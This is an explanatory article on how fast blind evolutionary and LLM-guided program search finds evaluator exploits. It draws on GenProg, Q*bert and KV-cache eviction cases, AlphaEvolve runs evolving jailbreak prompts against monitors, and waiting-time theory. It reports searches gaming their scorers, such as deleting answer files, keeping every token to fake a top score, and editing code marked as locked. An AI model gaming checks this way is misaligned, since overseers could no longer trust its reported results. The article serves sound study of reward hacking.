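# How quickly blind search finds exploits in its evaluator

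## What are blind search, an evaluator exploit and the time to an exploit?

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search modelled loosely on natural selection. It keeps a collection of candidate solutions, scores each one automatically, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the ones that scored well. Engineers have used it to design lenses and gaits for walking robots, and to repair faulty software. The score rarely covers everything the designer cares about, so the search sometimes ends with a candidate that scores very well but does not do the job.

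In a well-known case, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort. GenProg is a repair tool that takes a program with a bug and a set of tests, and evolves altered versions of the program until one passes every test. The tests in this case checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, adds in the keynote *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that more tests produced a better repair. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, includes the same story.

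In this case, each altered version of the program is a candidate, and the search space is the set of all candidates the search can produce. The tests are the evaluator, the procedure that scores a candidate; elsewhere the evaluator may be a simulator, a formula or a trained classifier. Selection is the step that keeps high scorers and drops the rest. The empty-list program is an evaluator exploit, a candidate that scores highly because of a gap between what the evaluator checks and what its designer wanted. A correct sort must return the numbers it received, in order, but the tests checked only the order. Evaluator coverage is the share of relevant situations and requirements that the evaluator checks. Weimer suggests that anyone writing tests for a repair tool take the simple precaution of asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass them.

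### One generation, step by step

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes the tool's procedure in enough detail to follow a single generation, which is one round of variation and selection over a population. The population is 40 versions of the faulty program, and the first 40 come from random changes to the original.

Scoring comes first. GenProg compiles each version and runs it on "positive" tests, which stand for behaviour worth keeping, and on a "negative" test, which exposes the bug. The score, or fitness, is a weighted sum:

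fitness = 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed)

A version that does not compile scores zero. Scoring one candidate once counts as one evaluation, however many tests it involves. Because of the weights, a version that removes the bug but breaks everything else can beat the original as a parent for the next round, although it cannot end the search. With five positive tests and one negative test, that version scores 10, while the untouched buggy program scores 5. Only a version that removes the bug and keeps the rest working reaches 15.

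In the selection step, GenProg discards versions with zero fitness and picks 20 versions to breed from. It picks them either by a lottery, in which a version's chance is proportional to its fitness, or by small tournaments, in which it takes the fittest of a few versions drawn at random. Le Goues and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results.

GenProg then applies variation operators, the rules that make new candidates from old ones. Recombination, also called crossover, takes two parents, picks a cutting point and swaps all the eligible statements after it. Mutation gives each eligible statement a small chance of change. When GenProg changes one, it is equally likely to delete it, insert a copy of another statement after it, or swap it with another statement. The selected versions and their offspring make up the next 40, and scoring starts again. The search stops when a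 version passes every test or after ten generations. On 16 C programs, with 100 trials each, about 77 percent of trials produced a patch that passed all the tests.

This loop is a blind search, which means it produces variants without predicting which will score well. Mutation deletes a statement at random, and only selection, which happens after scoring, directs the search towards better variants. Even so, a blind search can reflect much of its designers' judgement. GenProg changes only statements that the failing test executes, and it inserts only code that already exists in the program. Both rules limit the random changes, but neither predicts a score. In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call it surprising that random mutation of programs succeeds at all. They explain it partly by the fact that roughly 30 percent of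 random changes to source code do no harm, so the search can explore many variants that still work.

### When a language model writes the variants

Since 2025 a good deal of evolutionary search over programs has replaced random mutation with a large language model (LLM). The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced. The user supplies a starting program, with the parts open to change marked, and an evaluation function. The system then repeats this loop:

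1. A database of earlier programs supplies a parent and a few other programs as "inspirations".
2. The system builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions.
3. The language model writes an edit, usually as a passage of old code to find and new code to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns one or more scores.
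6. The child goes into the database with its scores.

*OpenEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version built from the same parts. These systems select programs within the database. In *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026), which builds on OpenEvolve, each program has a combined score between 0 and 1, and programs with higher scores are more likely to appear in later prompts. In *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the database ranks programs by score or by diversity and deletes some when it is full. Many of these databases also borrow from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best scorer in each of many categories of behaviour.

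LLM-driven evolution is much less blind than GenProg. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which reports on running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, describes its mutations as "not random character flips" but edits that respect the syntax and draw on the logic of the parent program. One experiment shows how much information can enter the search through the LLM. The task was to build the smallest possible sets of a certain kind in a plane over a finite field with *q* elements. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets smaller than the full *q*² points by on the order of *q* log *q*. The researchers then added to the prompt that a saving of about *q*^1.5 was possible, a hint that a random mutation operator could not have used, and the system at once found sets with savings of that order.

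The same channel makes exploits found by LLM-driven search harder to interpret. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their runs. Some of it came from verifiers that replaced a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete approximation. A candidate that passes such a check without meeting the condition may have begun as a lucky edit, or as one that the model's training on code and tests made likely from the start, and we can't tell which from the finished program. Such cases are good evidence about selection pressure, because a loophole that raises the score will survive and multiply wherever it came from, but they are weaker evidence about how fast a blind search would have found it. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, which had smaller models, used millions of model samples, while thousands are enough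 for AlphaEvolve. Richer prompts also account for some of that gap, so not all of it is due to what the models know.

### Exploits, surprises and overfitting

A strange result with a perfect score is not always an exploit. Babak Hodjat was testing a distributed computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the right input signal, and the search returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The experimenters suspected that the search was exploiting a bug in the fitness calculation, so they ran a solution on every possible case, and it was right every time. The search had used the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules to leave some rules out. Because the solution passed the exhaustive test, Lehman and colleagues class it as legitimate but unexpected.

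Unlike an exploit, an overfitted candidate does the intended task on the cases that the evaluator scores, but it fails on others. The empty-list program was an exploit because it did not sort even the lists in the tests. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit was overfitted. After 5,000 generations it perfectly distinguished a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, but only on the chip used in the experiment and only at the temperature of the laboratory. A held-out check, a test that people apply only to the results of the search, can expose both kinds of failure. To tell them apart, people have to look at what the candidate does on the cases it passed.

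That line will not settle every case. People could reasonably disagree about Thompson's circuit, for example. Lehman and colleagues count it as a valid solution because it met the stated goal, while an engineer who needed a thousand copies would call it a failure. Patches that remove functions are even harder to classify. In an early trial, GenProg had to repair a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests (the kind that send data to a server), and five tests covered other behaviour. GenProg removed POST handling altogether. Weimer reports that adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair. The first patch looks like an exploit, or at least like the result of a gap in test coverage. Another GenProg patch, for the directory server openldap, deleted a faulty loop and so limited the server to 127 request tags, but the software defines only about 30, so the limit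 has no practical effect.

Program repair researchers now usually compare a patch by hand with the developers' fix. Le Goues and colleagues argue in their retrospective that this standard is probably too strict. They say that deleting a function can be acceptable if the vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available. Whether such a patch is an exploit therefore depends on what the designer wanted. The designer may never have written that down, so any count of exploits is vague too.

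### Four clocks

The time to an exploit is the number of evaluations a search runs before its first exploit appears, unless another unit is stated. Published work also measures it in generations, calls to a language model, or hours. Le Goues and colleagues reported evaluations for GenProg because scoring takes up most of the computing time in most such searches and the count does not depend on the hardware.

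Converting generations to evaluations requires knowing the population size. A run of 50 generations with 300 candidates each makes 15,000 evaluations, while a run of 1,500 iterations with one candidate each makes 1,500. The second run has 30 times as many rounds but a tenth as many evaluations. If the first run produces an exploit in generation 5 and the second at iteration 900, the second found its exploit in fewer evaluations, because it had scored 900 candidates and the first had scored between 1,201 and 1,500.

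Even 15,000 is an upper limit, since some systems skip versions they have already tested. GenProg, for example, stores its scores and does not re-evaluate a version whose source code matches an earlier one.

The number of rounds is still useful to know if an exploit needs several successive changes, because it limits how many a candidate can have accumulated. A candidate in generation 5 has been through at most four rounds of selection, while one at iteration 900 could be the result of hundreds of successive edits. One of AlphaEvolve's faster methods for multiplying matrices took 15 mutations to reach, and a single round could not have made them one after another, however many candidates it produced.

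Evaluations are also easy to miscount in LLM-driven systems. The sample settings for OpenEvolve list 1,000 iterations and a population size of 500. If each iteration scores one new program, as in AlphaEvolve's loop, a run makes about 1,000 evaluations, and the 500 is only the number of programs that the database holds. A reader used to older evolutionary algorithms might multiply the two numbers and get 500,000. The OpenEvolve article still reports its progress by "generation".

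A single evaluation can also include a lot of searching. *MadEvolve* (2026), which applies the method to algorithms in cosmology, tunes a program's numerical parameters in an inner loop before it computes the score. Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that themselves search for a mathematical object within a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and each program may try millions of objects. If the loophole is in the check on those objects, counting programs can understate how many times the search tested that check by a factor of millions.

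One run can take fewer hours than another but more model calls. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with 20 parallel threads beat the best published bound on one problem much sooner than runs with two threads, but needed more model calls in total.

### Appearance, takeover and notice

The time to an exploit can be measured to when it first appears as a scored candidate, when it takes over the population, or when a person notices it. Another GenProg experiment shows the difference. The evaluator compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, but inspection showed that they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and without those files the comparison gave full marks to that program and all its peers.

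The exploit appeared when the deleting program ran. An exploit normally takes several rounds to take over, as a high scorer leaves more offspring than its rivals or, in an LLM-driven system, appears in more prompts. Here the perfect scores spread at once, without inheritance, because the program had damaged the evaluator that all the candidates shared. GenProg normally stops at the first version that passes every test, so an exploit like the empty-list program ends the run before it can produce descendants.

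Someone has to notice an exploit, by finding the scores suspicious, reading the code or watching the robot move, and how long that takes depends more on the researchers' habits than on the search. Those habits also affect what a run shows if it ends before anyone has seen an exploit. Statisticians call such a run censored, because its time to exploit is known only to exceed its length. That conclusion holds only if someone checked the candidates during the run. If people inspect only the final winner, an exploit may have appeared early, lost to a candidate with a better score and left no trace in the published account.

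## How often do published cases say how long the exploit took?

Researchers who describe an evaluator exploit seldom report how long the search took to find it. Lehman and colleagues used the field's mailing lists to collect first-hand anecdotes from people who had run the experiments, and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Only one of the 32, about Adrian Thompson's circuit, includes a number of generations. The circuit worked perfectly after 5,000, but the search could have started to rely on the chip's quirks at any point before then.

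### Timings in words

The other anecdotes have vague timings or none. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose, and "occasionally" got tall towers that never moved. Robots in the video game NERO "consistently" evolved a wiggle that carried them up walls they were supposed to walk around. Charles Ofria set up a test to remove any digital organism that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat at first and "later" rose again, because some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever the test's inputs appeared. None of these words gives a rate, since even "occasionally" could mean one run in three or one in fifty.

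Two anecdotes come closer to a measurement, but neither is about an exploit. Richard Lenski's team found that a complex logical function evolved in about half of the replicate populations in Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs evolve. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen noticed that evolving a controller for a simulated robot arm took five times as long as it had before, and traced the delay to a bug that had disabled the arm's main motor. Both teams had other runs to compare with. For most of the exploits in the collection, there is no sign that anyone reran the flawed set-up to see how often the exploit would recur.

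The exploit found fastest in the collection is probably Robert Feldt's. In 1997 he used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly but smoothly. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers "almost immediately", even for heavy bombers. The evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bug, but the simulator did. If a controller braked violently enough, the calculated force exceeded the largest number the program could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to braking that would have been disastrous in reality.

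"Almost immediately" is relative to what Feldt expected, so it could mean the first generation or the tenth. The anecdote is still decent evidence that an exploit can turn up well before a genuine solution would have, since Feldt had good reason to think the intended problem was hard.

It is slightly easier to estimate when GenProg deleted the answer files. The perfect scores appeared "after several generations". If the experiment used the settings that GenProg's creators published, with 40 candidates per generation and at most ten generations, GenProg deleted the files within about 400 evaluations. Lehman and colleagues do not give the settings for this experiment, so 400 is a guess.

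Researchers at DeepMind maintain another well-known list, which had about 60 examples in 2020. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the list's subject as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many of the examples come from reinforcement learning rather than evolution. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. One agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. Another agent, in a boat-racing game, went round in circles hitting the same bonus targets and never finished the race. A simulated walking robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

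Krakovna and colleagues don't report how much training passed before the exploit appeared in any of their examples, or what share of runs produced it. They were sorting exploits by cause, such as badly chosen intermediate rewards, mistaken human feedback and simulator bugs, and didn't need the timing for that.

### Five hours of Q*bert

One exploit in the collection has its own research paper with numbers, *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which aimed to show that a very basic evolution strategy could play Atari games as well as more elaborate methods. The strategy makes many copies of a neural network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, lets each copy play, and combines the best 50 into the next network. The game score is the evaluator.

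In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the search found two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the player's character lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it and collects points for the kill. The game fails to deduct a life, so the character can repeat the trick until the time limit. The second bug seems to have been unknown. If the character completes the first level in a particular sequence, the game does not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink and the character gains points rapidly while hopping about more or less aimlessly. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million, and that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, were unaware of the bug.

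The clock here is hours of training. The results in *Back to Basics* include three Q*bert scores for the basic strategy after one hour and three after five:

| Training time | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
| 5 hours | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |

Only one of the six scores is too high for ordinary play. The researchers' own version of a rival evolution strategy never scored above 12,775 in the same time. The blinking-platform bug therefore shows up in one of three results at five hours and in none at one hour. That gives a share of runs and a rough time window, which is available for almost none of the anecdotes. The window is rough partly because each group of scores is sorted from highest to lowest, so the 8,000 and the 263,242 may come from different runs. Both scores also describe the network at the end of training, rather than when some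 copy first set the platforms blinking.

The moment when a search finds an exploit is hard to define if scoring involves luck, because the search can produce the exploit several times before it gets a high score. The researchers tested the network 30 times with slightly different starting conditions, and 22 of the games ended with a low score. If the other eight scored just under a million, the average would be roughly the published 263,242. A network that triggers the bug in about a quarter of its games may well get a bad start in its one scored game, receive an ordinary score and be discarded.

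### The cache eviction runs

The case with the most complete timing comes from an LLM-driven search. While a language model processes a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in a key-value cache. The cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers use an eviction policy to discard most of it while trying to keep the tokens that matter. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies.

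Each candidate was a short Python program with one function that scored the tokens and another that returned a list of the tokens to keep. To score the program, the evaluator applied its policy to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran the model on samples from RULER, a benchmark that largely tests whether a model can find information in a long text. During the search, the policy was supposed to discard 83 percent of the tokens.

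The exploit required deleting only five characters. To keep the best *k* tokens, the original program called a standard function that rearranges the list of all tokens so that the *k* best come last, then took those with the slice `[-k:]`. In two runs, the language model's edits dropped the slice, so the program returned the whole rearranged list. The surrounding code kept every token on the list, so the cache evicted nothing. The evaluator did not check how many tokens were returned, so it rated these programs as superb eviction policies.

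Poudel and colleagues ran the two winning programs, which were supposed to discard 88 percent of the tokens, on the full benchmark. Both scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the 95.7 that the model scores with no compression. Inspecting the tokens showed that both programs had kept all of them. With the slice restored, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0.

The team reports enough of its settings to compare the runs. In the table below, islands are separate groups of programs that occasionally exchange members, population is the number of programs the database can hold, and temperature controls how random the language model's output is.

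| Run | Iterations | Islands | Population | Temperature | Best program at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 3 | 200 | 0.7 | Legitimate |
| Redux 1 | 500 | 9 | 400 | 0.7 | Legitimate |
| Redux 2 | 500 | 9 | 400 | 1.0 | Exploit |
| Redux 3, version 1 | 500 | 9 | 400 | 1.2 | Legitimate |
| Redux 3, version 2 | 500 | 12 | 600 | 0.9 | Exploit |
| Scaled run (v3b) | 1,500 | 12 | 600 | 0.5 | Exploit, by iteration 1,264 |

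The five shorter runs all started from the same program, and two of them ended on the exploit. Poudel and colleagues don't report when it appeared in either run, so it could have been at any iteration from the first to the 500th. The other three runs are censored, meaning they ended without finding the exploit. This is clearer than in most censored runs, because a program that kept every token would have beaten any genuine policy and so would almost certainly have finished on top if it had entered the database.

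The longer run, which Poudel and colleagues describe as older, started from a revised program. Markers in the code showed which part the language model was allowed to edit, and the token-selection function was outside them. But OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, and its default prompt did not mention them. At iteration 1,073, the best program was a legitimate policy that scored 90.7 on the evaluator's larger sample. By iteration 1,264, a new program led with 95.6, and an edit had removed the same five characters from the token-selection function.

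The exploit first appeared no later than iteration 1,264, which produced the leading program that the researchers found. It probably appeared after iteration 1,073, because a program that kept every token would have beaten the best score at that point, 90.7. Each iteration produced one program, so the exploit probably took between 1,074 and 1,264 evaluations. Most of those evaluations used little compute, since a quick test on a small sample rejected most programs, and only about 12 percent reached the database.

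The search had edited locked code long before it found an exploit there. Early in the run, on one of the islands, an edit outside the markers for the permitted area cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues do not list this edit as reward hacking, their term for an evaluator exploit.

The record has gaps even in this case. One appendix of the paper lists a check on the number of returned tokens among the rules for the longer run, but another attributes the exploit to the lack of an enforced check. A working check would have rejected the program, so the second account seems more likely. Two more runs of 1,500 iterations with different random seeds stalled before saving any results, and there was no time to repeat them before the paper's deadline. The bounds of 1,074 and 1,264 therefore come from a single run.

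### "Early runs" of AlphaEvolve

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design better probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful requests. They also used it to improve the prompt for an attacking model, which rewrites harmful requests to get them past the monitor. The evaluator for this second task counted a lack of response from the target as a success, and AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited this by producing jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers. The team mitigated the problem by changing the metric to count a lack of response as a failure.

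Kramár and colleagues say that the server crashes happened in "early runs". This places the exploit early in the project but doesn't show how long it took, because an early run can be long and the exploit could have appeared at any point in it. The search for probes generated and scored about 2,500 designs in a single large run, but the crashes happened in the other job, so they did not necessarily occur within 2,500 evaluations.

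The probe search had a milder problem. The best design's validation error dropped sharply near the start, and Kramár and colleagues attribute much of the drop to luck, since some random seeds happen to do well on the metric. They could see this because they had also plotted the error on separate test data over the course of the run, and it fell less than the validation error did. Few of the other cases include a plot like that.

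Georgiev and colleagues are less specific about the cheating in their AlphaEvolve runs. They mention that the search exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models as well as the leaky verifiers. In their conclusions, they present the cheating as a general observation from the project, without tying it to an iteration.

The table lists these cases. Thompson's circuit is better described as overfitted, but the table includes it because it is the only case in the collection with a reported number of generations.

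| System | Exploit | Clock | Value | What the value dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Relied on the quirks of one chip | Generations | 5,000 | The finished circuit | Lehman and colleagues |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Made the force calculation overflow to zero | None | "Almost immediately" | The first suspicious scores, compared with expectations | Lehman and colleagues |
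| GenProg | Deleted the answer files | Generations | "Several" | The sudden perfect scores | Lehman and colleagues |
| Evolution strategy playing Q*bert | Made the platforms blink and points pour in | Hours of training | Seen at 5, not at 1 | The trained network's score | *Back to Basics* |
| Cache eviction, Redux 2 | Dropped the slice and kept every token | Iterations | At most 500 | The best program at the end | Poudel and colleagues |
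| Cache eviction, Redux 3, version 2 | Same | Iterations | At most 500 | The best program at the end | Poudel and colleagues |
| Cache eviction, scaled run | Same, in locked code | Iterations | At most 1,264, probably after 1,073 | The exploit in the lead | Poudel and colleagues |
| AlphaEvolve, attack prompts | Crashed servers with very long prompts | Runs | "Early runs" | A stage of the project | Kramár and colleagues |
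| AlphaEvolve, mathematics | Exploited leaky verifiers and unreliable model answers | None | None | Nothing | Georgiev and colleagues |
| Lego stacking, boat race, walking robot | Various | None | None | Nothing | Krakovna and colleagues |

Only the cache eviction runs have a count that converts directly into evaluations, and all three of those counts are upper bounds.

### Why the counts are missing

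The main reason for leaving this out is that a run is usually useless for its original purpose once researchers find a loophole, so they fix the evaluator and start again. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small AlphaEvolve run, checking the results against measures that the search did not optimise, working out why those measures lag behind, and then launching a larger run. This is sensible, but it means that many exploits turn up in trial runs that readers never see. The large run reported in the paper uses an evaluator that researchers have already repaired in response to earlier exploits.

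Academic habits have a similar effect. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers conventionally report their final successful experiments as if they had run no others, and reviewers often punish those who don't. They add that many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a paper, and that surprising results are often irrelevant to the research question or get in its way. Someone studying robot gaits, for example, has little reason to search the logs for the generation in which an exploit started.

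Poudel and colleagues are a partial exception. For the longer run, they report the result at iteration 1,073, before the exploit, and treat the score at iteration 1,264 as a measurement artefact. That is the right choice for a paper about cache eviction, but readers can date the exploit only because the team also wrote a long appendix about what went wrong.

People also notice exploits late. A researcher who looks at the best program only when the run is over will naturally report the length of the run. Thompson's 5,000 generations and the limit of 500 iterations in the two shorter cache runs are both run lengths, and the exploits may have appeared much earlier.

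### How the choice of stories skews an estimate

These collections consist of stories that somebody thought worth telling, so they leave out runs in which the search failed to find a loophole that existed. Anyone who uses them to estimate how often a search finds an exploit will get too high an answer. The cache eviction runs are a small example. Poudel and colleagues described all five 500-iteration runs from that starting program, and two of the five found exploits. If they had described only those two, readers would have seen an exploit in every run.

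Leaving out runs that fail to find an exploit also makes exploits seem quicker to find than they are. Suppose each evaluation has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a certain exploit, and every run stops after 500 evaluations. Without the limit, the average wait would be 1,000 evaluations. With it, about 39 percent of runs find the exploit, and their average wait is about 230 evaluations, less than a quarter of the true average.

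Other kinds of selection have the opposite effect and make exploits look slower. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects surprises, and the simplest exploits may not surprise anyone. When a program scores well in the first generation because of a missing minus sign, researchers fix the bug quickly and don't write it up. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list Krakovna and colleagues describe, restricts the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks" and leaves out solutions that are merely suboptimal. That probably favours elaborate exploits, which may need a longer search. Exploits also look slower when the reported date is the end of the run or the day somebody noticed the exploit, rather than the date the search found it.

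The collections leave out searches that found no loophole, so they overstate how often a search finds one. This omission certainly biases the timings too, possibly by a lot, but nobody knows how many trivial early exploits researchers fix and forget. The reported times could therefore be too short or too long overall.

Adding more collections may not help, because they overlap. The list of specification gaming examples draws on earlier lists, so the same striking story can appear in several places and look like several pieces of evidence. A better estimate would need complete sets of runs, including those in which no exploit appeared. Among the cases here, the five cache eviction runs come closest, although the team ran them to test whether the search could get from a distant starting program to a kind of policy the team had already found.

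## What sets the waiting time in principle?

Since so few published cases have dates, it helps to work out how long a blind search should take in simple models. The simplest is a search that learns nothing and draws every candidate independently from the same pool. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the pool are exploits. Each evaluation misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* evaluations all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

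chance of an exploit within *n* evaluations = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The mean wait is 1/*p* evaluations and the median is about 0.69/*p*. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (Doerr, 2018) states the result for random search over any finite space, where *p* is the number of targets divided by the number of candidates. The size of the space doesn't matter by itself, so a space a million times larger gives the same wait if it also holds a million times as many exploits.

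The waits vary a great deal. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, half of all runs find an exploit by evaluation 693, but a tenth find one by evaluation 105 and another tenth need more than 2,300. Two runs with identical settings can therefore differ by a factor of 20. Failed evaluations also don't shorten the wait that remains, so after 2,000 of them the expected remaining wait is still 1,000. Because waits vary so much, a single dated run is weak evidence about the average. The long cache eviction run probably waited a little over 1,000 evaluations, which in this model would be unsurprising whether the true average were 500 or 10,000.

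### How selection changes *p*

An evolutionary search makes its candidates by altering the current parents, so *p* becomes the chance that the next variant is an exploit, and it changes whenever the parents do. The chance of avoiding an exploit for *n* evaluations is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where each subscript marks the evaluation that *p* applies to. If the values of *p* are small, an exploit becomes more likely than not once they add up to about 0.69.

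In the cache eviction runs, any program that still had the original token-selection function was one edit away from the exploit, so *p* may have stayed fairly steady. Other exploits are out of reach at the start. The Q\*bert bug with the blinking platforms requires the player to complete the first level in a particular way, so *p* is close to zero until ordinary progress on the game enables the network to complete a level.

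Selection can also lead the population away from an exploit if the candidates near it score badly. If every candidate except the exploit gets the same score, selection has no information to use. Computer scientists call this problem a needle in a haystack, and *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) points out that no algorithm can do better on it than exhaustive search.

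### Exploits that need several steps

Suppose an exploit needs two changes, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any evaluation. If both must occur at once, the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 and the average wait is about 1,000,000 evaluations. If one change alone raises the score and selection keeps it, the average wait is about 1,000 evaluations for that change and another 1,000 for the other, or 2,000 in total. With five changes, the average wait is about 10¹⁵ evaluations if all must occur at once, and about 5,000 if each raises the score in turn and selection keeps it.

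Doerr proves a general version of this sum. If a search climbs through a series of score levels and leaves level *i* for a higher one with probability at least *p*ᵢ, its expected time is at most the sum of the 1/*p*ᵢ. The sum is an upper limit because the search may skip levels. The wait also depends on how often the search builds on the improvements it keeps. If it picks the improved candidate as a parent only one time in ten, the wait for the remaining change grows from 1,000 evaluations to 10,000.

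The wait is longer if the halfway candidate scores worse than its parent. Theorists study this with "jump functions", in which a candidate is a string of *n* bits and the score rises with the number of ones, except for a valley of lower scores just before the all-ones string. A simple search that holds one candidate, and replaces it only with a mutant that scores at least as well, gets stuck with *k* zeros left and has to flip all of them at once. According to *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021), the chance of doing so in one mutation is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *n*⁻ᵏ, if each bit flips with probability 1/*n*. For a string of 100 bits, the average wait is about 27,000 evaluations when *k* is two and about 2.7 million when *k* is three. A search that can flip only one bit at a time never crosses the valley.

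Sometimes accepting a worse candidate can help a search, but not on every problem. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) shows that the Metropolis algorithm, which does this, is significantly faster than searches that never do on one test problem with valleys. But *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* describes the valley in jump functions as very hard for the same algorithm. Scores inside that valley lead back towards the edge, so a search that enters it tends to climb back out on the same side.

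Some of the known exploits seem to fit these patterns. Krcah's jumping creatures could probably evolve into the motionless tower through steps that were each rewarded, since a slightly taller body has a slightly higher centre of gravity. Feldt's aircraft brake looks more like a valley, because harder braking should have increased the stress and worsened the score until the force overflowed to zero. The search still found the overflow almost immediately, most likely because many random controllers braked hard enough to trigger it from the start. In that case, the search never had to cross the valley.

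### The evolution of EQU in Avida

The best experimental evidence on rewarded steps comes from Avida, a system of self-copying programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. A program ran faster, and so left more offspring, if it performed any of nine logic functions. The two simplest each doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The shortest program for EQU that the team could write had 19 instructions. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the simplest function.

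The team then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more than a billion programs in total without finding it. They tested about 21.5 million different programs each, against 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards, because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster. With all nine rewards, selection had brought programs so close to EQU that in 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first EQU program differed from its parent by a single mutation.

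No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues tried 36 schemes that withheld the reward for one or two simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once under every scheme. The difference between 34 and 46 percent could be due to chance. If the same is true of exploits, removing partial credit for one step towards an exploit may barely delay it, because the search can take another route.

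Some of the steps were harmful. Lenski and colleagues traced one lineage through the 111 genetic changes that led to EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 had no effect. The last change before EQU disabled one of the two simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two individuals had this version of the program, but the next mutation in one of their lines produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, it depended on a harmful mutation just before it. A search that immediately discards every worse candidate would have missed those three routes, though it might have found others.

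EQU was the intended function, and the team had set the rewards to rise with difficulty. Nobody designs such a series of rewards for an exploit, but an evaluator that gives partial credit can create one by accident. Most evaluators in evolutionary search give partial credit, because the search also needs it to reach the intended solution.

### The arrival of the frequent

Blind search also finds some behaviours early because many candidates produce them. Biologists distinguish the genotype, the encoded information that mutation changes, from the phenotype, the resulting form or behaviour that selection acts on. In program repair, the genotype is the source code and the phenotype is what the program does when it runs. Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype, and some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others.

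Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, derived how long a population takes to discover a new phenotype:

*T* = −ln(1 − α) / (*N* × *L* × μ × φ)

Here *T* is the number of generations after which the chance of a discovery reaches α, *N* is the population size, *L* is the length of the genotype and μ is the chance that any one letter mutates. The term φ is the chance that a mutation turns a genotype with the current phenotype into one with the new phenotype. For the median, α is one half and the numerator is 0.69. The product *N* × *L* × μ is roughly the number of mutants per generation, so the median wait is 0.69/φ mutants, which is the formula for independent sampling with φ in place of *p*.

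The fitness of the new phenotype doesn't appear in the formula at all, since selection can't favour something that has not yet arisen.

The derivation assumes that:

- mutations are so rare that an offspring hardly ever has two
- the whole population has the same phenotype and the same fitness
- the population is diverse enough for its possible mutants to be typical of that phenotype as a whole

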